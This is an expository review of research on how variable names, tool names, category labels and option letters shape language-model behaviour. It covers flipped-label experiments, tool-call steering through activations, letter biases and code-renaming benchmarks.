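A descriptive name such as `count_overdue` adds information that the prompt may not contain anywhere else. The model's weights link "overdue" to late payments, and attention can carry that information to the point where the model is writing its answer.

Category labels do this too, but they also collect information from the prompt. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) traced how information flows through GPT models that learn a classification task from examples in the prompt. In the shallow layers, information from each example gathers at its label word, and the deep layers then use it to make the prediction. A label can collect information from its example only if it comes after the example, because attention in these models can't reach later text.

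In a prompt that labels each refund request `refund`, the hidden state at the label can therefore combine the ordinary meaning of "refund" with what the model has gathered from the message. If the label is `K4` instead, nearly all the useful information has to come from the examples. Tracing the flow of information doesn't by itself show how much each source contributes. Behavioural tests put the two sources in conflict by flipping the labels, so that positive reviews are labelled "negative".

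How much a model relies on the word itself may depend on its training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns and varied how many words always played the same role. They then replaced the model's internal representation of role A with that of role B, or the reverse, and counted how often the model switched to the answer for the opposite pattern. It switched in 98% of cases when every word could play either role, but in almost none when each word had one fixed role. The models trained on fixed roles were still nearly always right on new sequences of the same kind. They could use a simpler method, since the word alone identified its role.

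Li and Webb then tested the models on sequences in which the words had swapped roles. Models with a vocabulary of 100 words failed if each word had played only one role in training, but models with larger vocabularies passed either way. Ordinary code resembles the single-role training data, because a variable called `i` is usually a counter and one called `filename` usually holds a filename. A model trained on such code can often do well by relying on the names, and only testing it on a program with renamed variables would reveal this.

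### Steering the choice of a tool

A tool's name acts through both routes when a model calls the tool, which it does by writing the name and some arguments, such as `get_weather` and "Tokyo". The name on the tool list may describe what the tool does, and the model also has to reproduce it. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed which tool a model chose by altering its internal activations. Their main experiments used eight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

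Each prompt listed 15 tools, gave a request and opened the tool call, so that the next thing for the model to write was a tool's name. For each tool, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompt over two example requests. They called this average a tool vector. To switch a new request from tool *a* to tool *b*, they added a fraction of the difference between the two tool vectors to the hidden state *h* at that position:

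*h* → *h* + 0.7(*h̄*_b − *h̄*_a).

They made this change once, in the last layer, and let the model write the rest normally. Fifteen tools give 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs. The models switched to the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. Without the change, they named the target in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors of the same length caused a switch in no more than three pairs.

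Many of the failures came from tool names that begin with the same token. A change at the last prompt token in the last layer affects only the first token of the output. Four of the tools had names beginning with `get`, so pushing a weather request towards `get_news` only made the model write `get`, which it was going to write anyway. It then finished the name as `get_weather`, because the prompt still asked about the weather. The method can therefore succeed on at most 165 pairs of starting tool and target tool. Each of the other eleven tools can be reached from 14 starting tools, which makes 154 pairs. Starting from each of those eleven, the method can also reach at most one of the four `get` tools, which adds 11. The three strongest models reached 161 to 163.

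The researchers also tested other sets of names, and the results varied enormously.

| Names on the tool list | Pairs switched, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Original names, four beginning with `get` | 118 to 163 (eight models) |
| Names with 15 different first tokens | 165 to 188 (three models) |
| Readable names, with tool descriptions | 187 to 209 (seven models) |
| `tool_00` to `tool_14`, with tool descriptions | 0 to 2 (seven models) |

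The readable names in the third row presumably also had different first tokens, since the original list allows only about 165 switches. Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse in the last row to the same limit as before, rather than to the models depending on meaningful names. All the anonymous names begin with the token `tool_`. Steering can select that token, but the model then completes the number from its existing state, which still reflects the original request.

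Other results support this explanation. Without steering, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool every time under both kinds of names, although Gemma 3 4B fell from 100% to 80%. In a separate test on airline tasks, the researchers gave 14 tools anonymous names in two arrangements. A simple classifier trained to identify the upcoming tool from hidden states in one arrangement worked as well in the other. The classifier therefore didn't need the names, but it may have detected what the user wanted rather than a decision about the tool, because the descriptions and conversations stayed the same. A fairer test of meaning would use arbitrary names with different first tokens.

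The researchers also shuffled the readable names among the tools, so that the weather tool might be listed as `play_music`. In five of the seven models, the steering direction then followed the listed name rather than the one a reader would expect, so the pairing in the prompt outweighed the name's usual meaning. This doesn't show whether a different name makes a model choose a tool more often, which would require behavioural tests.

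Steering in the last layer could work just by raising the logit of the target's name. To check this, the researchers built a second direction from only the output weights of the names and compared it with the tool vectors in three models, using names with different first tokens. In the last layer, the second direction switched all 210 pairs, more than the tool vectors did. In the middle layers, the tool vectors switched more pairs, 108 to 37 at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B and 63 to 9 at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers picked these layers because the gap was largest there, but the tool vectors also did better at the same layers on other requests with the original names. So part of the choice exists before the model prepares to write a particular name.

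A patching experiment on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B took a request for one tool and replaced one layer's attention output at the last prompt token with the output from a request for another tool. Patching a layer about two thirds of the way through the model closed about 40% of the gap between the two tools' logits. In Gemma, attention from that token to the listed tool names rose mainly in later layers. The model may therefore select a tool first and then retrieve its name, though a rise in attention to the names doesn't prove that the model uses them.

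Argument names mattered as well. When the researchers supplied the tool's name and replaced argument names such as `location` with `p1` and `p2`, the share of calls that used the listed argument names fell from 70% to 10% in Gemma 3 4B, from 27% to 0% in Qwen 3 4B and from 53% to 30% in Llama 3.1 8B. In this test, unlike in the steering experiments, the researchers did not alter the hidden states, so this is an ordinary naming effect.

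### From small open models to the largest ones

Apart from that test of argument names, these experiments give little evidence of how large naming effects are. A successful patch shows that a hidden state can change the output, but not how often a new name would change that state enough to do so, or whether the model has another way to do the task. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a mechanism other than binding IDs.

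The evidence on model size is mixed. Binding IDs had clearer effects in larger models, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of mechanisms in three model families from 2 to 72 billion parameters. But the small transformers that Li and Webb trained reached the same answers as Llama 3 70B on the ABA and ABB patterns by partly different means. The small models marked the roles in a similar way, but then applied the rule by rotating the hidden state instead of using the later two types of heads.

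The tool experiments covered only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and mostly single requests. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and agents often work through long tasks in which names recur hundreds of times. The developers of the strongest models don't publish the weights, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on those models. Public evidence on how names affect them has to come mainly from changing the prompt and measuring the output.

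## Category words and option letters as answers

Classification prompts are convenient for studying renaming because the model's answer is one of the names. For example, a prompt might contain four short film reviews, each followed by a label, and then a fifth review for the model to label.

| Review | Usual labels | Flipped labels | Unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | positive | negative | foo |
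| I want my two hours back | negative | positive | bar |
| The jokes never land | negative | positive | bar |
| Beautifully acted | positive | negative | foo |
| A delight from start to finish | ? | ? | ? |

With the usual labels, a model answers "positive" whether it follows the examples or the ordinary meaning of the words. With flipped labels, it answers "negative" if it follows the examples and "positive" if it follows the ordinary meaning. With foo and bar, it answers "foo" if it follows the examples, but can only guess if it relies on word meanings alone.

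This prompt contains no instruction. If it began with "Classify each review as positive or negative", the flipped examples would contradict the instruction, and neither answer would be clearly wrong.

### Answer words against instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, compared how much the answer words and the surrounding instruction influence models. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 prompt templates and 13 sets of answer words, and tested models with 235 million to 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned most of the models on a few labelled examples, and put the examples in the prompt only for GPT-3.

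Replacing the instruction with an irrelevant remark about fish stock made no practical difference to how fast the models learned. With no examples, the instruction-tuned model T0++ scored 78% both when the prompt asked whether the inference was justified and when it asked whether the text was grammatical. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have scored only 52.7%.

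The answer words mattered much more. After 32 examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the sentence followed than when "no" meant that. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0 learned faster from the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a sensible question with the answers "cat" and "dog". Even the near-synonyms "agree" and "disagree" worked much worse than "yes" and "no", and it took 256 examples to close the gap.

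Webson and Pavlick consider it a good sign that models learn slowly with reversed or arbitrary answer words, because it means that word meanings affect them, but they were troubled that the answer words could matter more than the question. They compared answer words only in ALBERT and T0, so the comparison doesn't show that the same is true of current models.

### Random labels and flipped labels

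In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) asked whether models learn which label goes with which input from the examples in a prompt. They tested six language models, each with two scoring methods, on 26 datasets. Each prompt normally had 16 examples. When they replaced every label with one drawn at random from the task's own labels, scores fell by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification tasks and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

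They concluded that the examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. They also tested random English words as labels, again assigned at random. When the models predicted labels from the text, their scores were 5 to 16 points lower with these words than with random labels from the right set. The foo and bar prompt above differs because its labels are consistent, so a model can learn them.

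It is tempting to infer that the models ignored the pairing of inputs and labels, but a model that used every label might also score well with random ones. As a simplified illustration, let *L* be the log-odds the model starts with in favour of a word's usual meaning. Suppose each correctly labelled example adds *e* and each wrongly labelled one subtracts *e*. After *n* examples, *m* of them correct, the log-odds are

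*L* + *e*(2*m* − *n*).

If 8 of 16 labels are correct, the examples cancel out and the model keeps the usual meaning. If all 16 are flipped, the log-odds of the usual meaning are *L* − 16*e*, and the model switches to the new meaning once 16*e* is larger than *L*. Unlike random labels, flipped labels give the model a consistent alternative to adopt.

Min and colleagues gave two smaller models examples whose labels were all wrong, which in a two-class task means the labels were flipped. In classification, MetaICL, with 774 million parameters, kept 92% of the improvement it had gained from correctly labelled examples. GPT-J, with 6 billion, lost nearly 10%. Both still did better than with no examples, so they had not adopted the flipped meanings.

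Other researchers soon disputed the general conclusion. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) measured how strongly performance depends on correct labels in 17 datasets. This sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero, meaning wrong labels helped a little, to 0.815 for a hate speech dataset. Averaging over many tasks can hide such differences.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test on Llama and Falcon models with every number of examples that fit in the prompt. They also measured the probability the models gave to the correct label. When a model could do the task with correct labels, random labels almost always reduced that probability significantly, even if accuracy barely changed. The effect grew with more examples and was larger in bigger models. Kossen and colleagues therefore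 suggest that Min and colleagues saw little effect partly because they used only 16 examples and mostly smaller models, and did not measure probability.

They also built a task that the models couldn't have seen in training, identifying which of two members of the research team had written a private message. All but one of the models did better than chance. Those models must have learned something from the examples about which label went with which writing style, because nothing in the training data linked them.

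### Which models follow flipped labels?

The best-known flipping experiment is by Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They tested models from five families on six two-class tasks, giving 16 examples per class and flipping a growing share of the examples' labels. They still scored answers by the labels' usual meanings, so accuracy below 50% meant that a model was following the flipped examples. A model normally right 80% of the time would score 20% if it flipped perfectly.

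The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%. Small models changed much less and often stayed above 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a word's meaning emerges as models get larger.

The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, weakens this conclusion because it fell to about chance but not below it. Wei and colleagues classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which makes the link between size and flipping partly circular. Training clearly matters too. The Flan-PaLM models, which are PaLM models with extra training on instructions, never fell below chance even when every label was flipped.

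The same models also received foo and bar as labels. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, and only the largest could do some tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion. Instruction tuning helped with these labels, as the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the ordinary PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points. So instruction tuning made models better at learning new labels but also made familiar words harder to override. The tuning data used ordinary words as labels, so a model could do well on it by relying on their meanings.

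Symbol tuning replaces the category words in this training data with arbitrary symbols. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), researchers fine-tuned four Flan-PaLM models this way on 22 datasets, using about 30,000 symbols. When a prompt has neither instructions nor meaningful labels, a model can work out the task only from the examples. The training improved results on new tasks, especially those without instructions or meaningful labels. On some datasets, it also restored the models' ability to follow flipped labels, which instruction tuning had removed. This agrees with Li and Webb's experiments on small transformers, in which the models came to rely on a word itself when it always had the same role in training.

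Kossen and colleagues reject a sharp division between large models that learn flipped labels and small ones that don't. The Llama and Falcon models they tested predicted flipped labels better than chance, but remained less certain than with the usual labels. Adding examples eventually stopped narrowing this gap. An instruction explaining the flip helped when there were few examples, but made no difference when there were many. The researchers conclude that examples can reduce the effect of meanings learned in training but not remove it.

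### A rate that is always zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports a much stronger result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using up to eight examples with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override what labels mean to models of this size.

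The zero comes from the definition. Let *y* be the correct label under the usual meanings and φ(*y*) the label that the flipped examples call for. The override rate is the probability

P(answer = *y* and answer = φ(*y*)).

In the two-class tasks, φ swaps the labels. In the others, it moves each label to the next one in a cycle. Either way, φ(*y*) differs from *y*, so a single answer can't equal both. A model that flipped every label perfectly would also have a rate of zero, so the metric doesn't measure whether a model flips labels.

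The next table shows the study's accuracy figures for five of the models on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows how far accuracy moved from its usual level towards the level of a perfect flip. A model that guesses is at 50%.

| Model | 8 correct examples | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped | Progress to a full flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
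| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% | 11% |

With eight flipped examples, the base Llama model gave the flipped answer 62.6% of the time. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, text-davinci-002 reached 84% on the same scale, but with 32 examples and averaged over six tasks. Accuracy in Krishna Kumar's experiment was still falling between four and eight examples, so the test may have stopped before some models had been given enough examples.

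The prompts also contained an instruction, such as to classify a review as POS or NEG, that stayed the same when the examples were flipped. An instruction-tuned model that kept the usual meanings may have given the instruction more weight than the examples, which could help explain why the instruction-tuned Llama flipped less than the base model.

Low accuracy alone does not prove flipping. On hate speech, three of the models scored between 34.6% and 36.4% with eight flipped examples, but all three already scored below 50% with no examples. Researchers need to compare each score with the same model's accuracy with correct examples and with no examples.

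Other tests are also evidence against a strict size limit. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) includes models with other architectures, including versions of Zamba2 and Mamba2 with just over a billion parameters. On tasks that depended on the text in the prompt, all the models got better at giving flipped labels when they saw flipped examples, though those with ordinary attention improved most. Improvement is a weaker result than a complete flip, but it shows that small models use the labels.

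The number of examples seems important. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned flipped labels for the sentiment of financial news, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. The task also matters. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Examples in the prompt worked very badly, and fine-tuning worked much better. The puzzle is harder than judging a film review because the model has to trace a path before it can apply the new labels.

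The largest model Krishna Kumar tested has 12 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how the much larger models in use at the end of 2026 would respond to flipped labels.

### What familiar words add

Even if a model can learn to answer with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", its answers may be more reliable with meaningful ones such as "positive" and "negative". *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares four versions of the same twelve-example prompts in Qwen, SmolLM3 and Llama models. The two labels are "foo" and "bar", the invented words "zorp" and "quil", the categories' own names (such as "animal" and "food"), or those same names swapped.

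The researchers measured the margin by which the model favoured the right label over the wrong one. The margin was about three times as large when the labels were the category's own words as when they were arbitrary symbols. In Qwen, the margin with category words reached 5.4 on a natural logarithmic scale, making the right label about 220 times as probable as the wrong one. A third of that margin would make it only about 6 times as probable. The model picks the right label in both cases, so a test that counted only correct answers would not show the difference.

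Part of the difference came from the feed-forward networks. Removing most of them reduced the margin by 3.8 with meaningful labels and by 1.1 with symbols. The models therefore seem to process meaningful labels partly through mechanisms that matter little for arbitrary ones.

Familiar words can also help with practical tasks. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), models had to detect online promotion of illicit goods and services. Meaningful labels gave better results than abstract ones at every number of examples tested, although examples with abstract labels still gave better results than no examples.

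The set of labels in the examples can also restrict a model's answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with up to 8 billion parameters eight examples such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog". With a balanced mix of "cat" and "dog" labels, accuracy on new descriptions of dogs was between 51% and 86%. When all eight examples had the label "cat", accuracy was 12% or lower. In Qwen3 8B, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were.

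Liu then labelled the examples with a mixture of foo, bar, vex, nit and orb. The models assigned between 42% and 67% of the probability to these five strings and less than 0.2% to "dog". Liu argues that the models retrieve an answer from the labels they have seen instead of inferring the task. But base models are trained to continue text, and after eight examples with nonsense labels, another nonsense label is a reasonable continuation.

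The experiments that looked inside the models are harder to explain this way. In Llama 3.2 1B, Liu could read the correct animal from the middle layers almost every time, even when every example had the label "cat". By layer 14 of 16, the correct answer had disappeared. The model had computed the right category, but the pattern of labels determined its output.

Prompt format also mattered. Instruction-tuned models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points between balanced and single-label examples when Liu used plain text. Using the chat format that Llama 3.2 3B was trained on reduced its gap to 18 points. The examples in a prompt should therefore cover every category the model may need, especially with a small base model.

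### Preferring a letter or a position

Option letters such as A and B have almost no meaning that could favour one category over another. When Kossen and colleagues used them as sentiment labels, the models learned equally well whether A stood for negative or positive. They learned the letters more slowly than the usual words, but faster than the same words with their meanings swapped. A model can still prefer one letter when it chooses between options. This preference is hard to measure because A is normally the first option, so a model that often picks A may prefer either the letter or the first position.

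Researchers can separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position by listing the options in both orders. In an invented example, a model chooses A 80% of the time when A comes first and 70% when B comes first, and A and B are equally often the better option. The average is 75%, so the preference for the letter A adds 25 points to an even split. The two rates differ by 10 points, so coming first adds 5 points and coming second subtracts 5. If the model preferred only the first position, the rates would be equally far above and below 50%.

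Shuffling the options on an exam question usually gives each option a new letter as well as a new position, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two. In Kamal and colleagues' experiments, reordering options changed many more answers than replacing the letters with other symbols. This shows that order matters, but not how much of the change comes from a preference for particular letters.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used both orders in a study of repeated two-player games. In each round, the model and its opponent chose action A or B, and the prompt listed the points for every combination. In one example, A gave the model 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on the opponent's move, and B gave it 9.6 or 7.9, so the model should choose B whatever it expects the opponent to do.

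In most games the best action depends on how the opponent plays, so the researchers trained a simple classifier to estimate the opponent's strategy from the model's hidden states. They worked out which action would earn the most against that strategy, then measured the probability the model gave that action in 1,000 games. The payoffs were random, so neither letter had an advantage overall.

When the best action was A, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best action was B, the model gave it a much lower probability, which varied widely from game to game. The model still favoured A when the researchers put B before A, so they call the effect an action-letter bias rather than a preference for the first option.

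Sobotka and colleagues also ran games with the letters Z and Y to test whether the hidden states and the model's written answers still contained accurate estimates of the opponent's behaviour. The accuracy hardly changed. They don't report whether the model preferred Z or Y when choosing an action. The evidence for a letter bias therefore comes from reversing A and B, and it doesn't show what happens with less familiar letters.

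Adding the opponent's estimated strategy to the prompt made the choices more balanced. The best action became more probable when its letter was B, but game scores did not consistently improve. The prompt allowed only a single letter as the answer, so the model had to combine several pieces of information without writing down intermediate steps. A letter may have more influence under those conditions.

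Tests on newer models fit this explanation. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, favoured B instead of A. The researchers describe no reversed-order test for this model, so it may have preferred either the letter B or the second position. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before answering and showed little of the bias. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out what it expected the opponent to do. Because these are different models, the comparison can't show that reasoning alone removed the bias.

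Labels can also affect choices that have no correct answer. In the moral dilemmas that Lin discusses, new option labels reversed many of the models' preferences. Rephrasing the instruction "Respond with one word only" as a question also changed their judgments.

### Correcting for the preference

Asking a question twice with the options swapped is enough to correct for a model's preference for a letter or a position, even without knowing which it prefers. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 90% (log-odds of 2.20) when it is option A and 60% (log-odds of 0.41) when it is option B. If the preference adds a fixed amount to the log-odds in one case and subtracts it in the other, averaging cancels it. The average is 1.30, which corresponds to a probability of 79%. Half the difference between the two log-odds is 0.90, so the preference multiplies the odds of whichever answer is option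 A by about 2.5.

This correction assumes that the preference is equally strong for every question. Calibration, which takes less compute, makes a similar assumption. It estimates the preference once, for example from a prompt with no real content, and adjusts all later answers. Such methods can fail when the examples produce a strong preference. In Liu's experiments with a single repeated label, a 40-point gap remained after calibration.

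Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, so testing every order takes 24 runs per question. Four rotations are enough to put every option under each letter once. Because the letters stay in alphabetical order, each option also appears once in each position, so averaging over the rotations removes preferences for letters and for positions together. Finding out which preference the model has would also require listing the letters in a different order, as Sobotka and colleagues did with two actions.

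## Removing meaningful names from code

A model reading a program could in principle ignore the names in it, whereas a model classifying messages has to write the category names. How much the model's performance drops when code has no meaningful names depends on what it has to work out from the code.

In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick what a program is for and what it returns for a given input. They used application-style programs from ClassEval and contest programs from LiveCodeBench. The researchers replaced the identifiers with placeholders such as `class1` and `var1`, look-alike names, terms from an unrelated field such as `adrenaline_fd`, or misleading names.

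### Explaining what a program is for

For the first question, the models wrote summaries, and GPT-4o scored each one against a reference summary. Le and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100 and pooled the results across renaming schemes.

| Code summarised | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, whole classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
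| ClassEval, single methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

Summaries of whole classes lost between 11 and 29 points. Summaries of contest code lost at most 5.6, and Llama 4's score rose slightly.

One ClassEval program implements Minesweeper, the game in which a player uncovers squares on a grid without hitting a mine. When the code had its original names, including `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, GPT-4o described the game and how a player wins. After renaming, GPT-4o described the code line by line, as updates to a grid and to neighbouring cells, and never mentioned a game. Such a description can be accurate and still score badly, because the reference summary states the program's purpose. A programmer who knows Minesweeper might recognise it from how the code counts mines around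 each square, so some of the lost points probably reflect a failure to recognise the program. In other programs, the names may be the only evidence of the purpose.

The purpose of a contest program is usually clear from what it computes. One LiveCodeBench function pairs each character of a string with the one at the same distance from the other end, and sets both to whichever comes first in the alphabet. The result reads the same in both directions, so a model can infer that the function makes a palindrome whatever the variables are called. Renaming also removed less information from contest programs, since their variable names are usually much shorter than those in ClassEval. Shen and colleagues similarly found that renaming had less effect on type inference when the nearby code was enough to determine the type.

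The four models' scores for whole classes ranged from 86.2 to 87.7 with the original names and from 58.7 to 76.7 after renaming, so informative names can hide differences between models. GPT-4o's large drop is hard to interpret because GPT-4o also scored its own summaries. The pooled results also include misleading names, which may have led a model to describe the wrong purpose rather than only miss the right one.

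### Predicting what a program returns

In a preliminary test by Le and colleagues, removing meaningful names from code lowered first-try accuracy from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval. Renaming shouldn't affect a model that traces the code correctly. Le and colleagues don't say which model or renaming scheme produced these figures.

The main experiment used 96 LiveCodeBench programs and 37 ClassEval programs with many branches and loops. Each model ran five times on each program and was told to reason step by step before answering. The table gives average first-try accuracy in percent.

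| Programs | Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated terms | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| ClassEval | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval | DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| ClassEval | Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
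| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

The paper's abstract describes these results as consistent reductions, but its conclusion calls scores of this kind largely invariant. The table supports the abstract, since accuracy fell in 31 of the 32 comparisons. But nine of the drops are smaller than two points, and the comparisons aren't independent, because a model's four renamed scores on each benchmark are all compared with the same original score. A single ClassEval program accounts for 2.7 points, so a drop of a few points there could easily be due to chance.

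The drop also depends heavily on the replacement. Averaged over the four models, placeholders lowered accuracy by 7.0 points on LiveCodeBench and 3.7 on ClassEval. Look-alike names lowered it by about 14 and 9 points, close to the drops in the preliminary test. Placeholders and look-alikes both remove the meaning, so the extra loss with look-alikes probably comes from their being hard to tell apart. The placeholder figures are therefore the better estimate of how much accuracy falls when names lose their meaning. They may still include some other effect, because misleading names also give no useful information but lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points on LiveCodeBench.

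### Do names call up memorised answers?

Le and colleagues suggest that familiar names prompt models to recall code and outputs memorised during training. To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs that should change each program's output, and they excluded programs with only a few possible outputs, such as those that return only true or false. A model that relies on recall may then give the old output instead of working out the new one.

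On LiveCodeBench with the original names, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times and Llama 4 nine times. With look-alike names, each model gave it five times. With misleading names, GPT-4o gave it twice and Llama 4 three times. This is good evidence that models sometimes recall an answer and that names help them do it.

However, recall doesn't explain most of the drop in accuracy. Misleading names reduced recall the most but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the original inputs by only 0.6 points. Look-alike names reduced recall less but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 14.2 points. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, yet look-alike names lowered its accuracy there by 7.5 points.

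A name can also help a model recognise an algorithm without recalling any particular answer. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) describes a Java program that calls a function named `binomialCoefficient` with the values 3 and 2. The model recognised the formula for the number of ways to choose two items from three, and answered 3. When the researchers removed the name and added useless code, the model followed the program step by step and reached the same answer. Unlike a memorised output, the formula works for new inputs too, but it would give the wrong answer if the code contained a bug.

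Rong and colleagues also asked four open models true-or-false questions about what programs return. Obfuscating the code, which makes it harder to read without changing what it does, lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points. The researchers then increased the models' attention to the parts of each program that affect its output. This recovered much of the lost accuracy without restoring any names, so the models could do much of the task without them. The results combine renaming with three other kinds of obfuscation, such as adding useless code, so they don't show how much of the drop came from renaming.

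Le and colleagues released their renamed ClassEval programs as a benchmark called ClassEval-Obf. Most scores on it differ from the original scores by 3 to 7 points, and they take this as a sign that the benchmark measures reasoning more reliably. But a small difference shows only that renaming had little effect on the scores, not how the models reached their answers.

### People and models on the same programs

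People use names as shortcuts too. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions, and collected 600 answers. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) then gave the same functions to seven small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares the students with the two most accurate models.

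| Version of the code | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original variable names | 40.5% | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Neutral names | 38.7% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% |
| Altered control flow | 34.2% | 57.0% | 37.6% |
| Renamed, with altered control flow | 31.1% | 56.2% | 33.0% |

Neutral names barely changed accuracy for the students or for either model. None of the other five models got more than 16% right with the original names, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of renaming.

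The design may explain why the effect is so small. Even in the "original" version, the researchers had replaced the function's name with a neutral one such as `myFunct`, so the comparison covers only the other names. This removed descriptive names such as `binomialCoefficient`, which might let a reader answer without studying the code. The misleading versions had a false but descriptive function name, so they differ from the neutral versions in both function and variable names.

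Renaming slowed the students, who took about 140 seconds on average with the original variable names and about a minute longer with obfuscated code. In a separate test of nine models, the average reasoning before a correct answer barely lengthened, from 911 tokens with the original names to 925 with neutral ones.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also checked whether students and models found the same items difficult. For the four models trained to reason before answering, the rank correlation with the students' accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47, where 1 means the same order of difficulty. For the other three models, it was 0.10 or less. Low accuracy can't fully explain this gap, because two of the reasoning models were right only about 5% of the time.

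The most experienced students, those with a year or more in the language, scored higher with misleading variable names (55.6%) than with the original ones (40.5%). No model showed a similar improvement. But only 11 students had that much experience with JavaScript and 15 with Python, so the result could easily be due to chance.

### Translating and completing code

Renaming may matter less when a model only has to translate a program into another language. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate short functions from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript into Python. Five obfuscation methods, two of which renamed identifiers, lowered GPT-4.1's average success rate only from 92.9% to 90.0%. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B's rate fell from 71.8% to 59.6%, but Qwen3-Coder 30B's rose from 88.3% to 90.5%.

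For Java, Wen and colleagues report the effect of renaming separately. The seven models averaged 58.2% with names such as `v0` and `v1`, compared with 54.1% for the original code. A model can copy `v0` into the translated program without identifying what it stands for.

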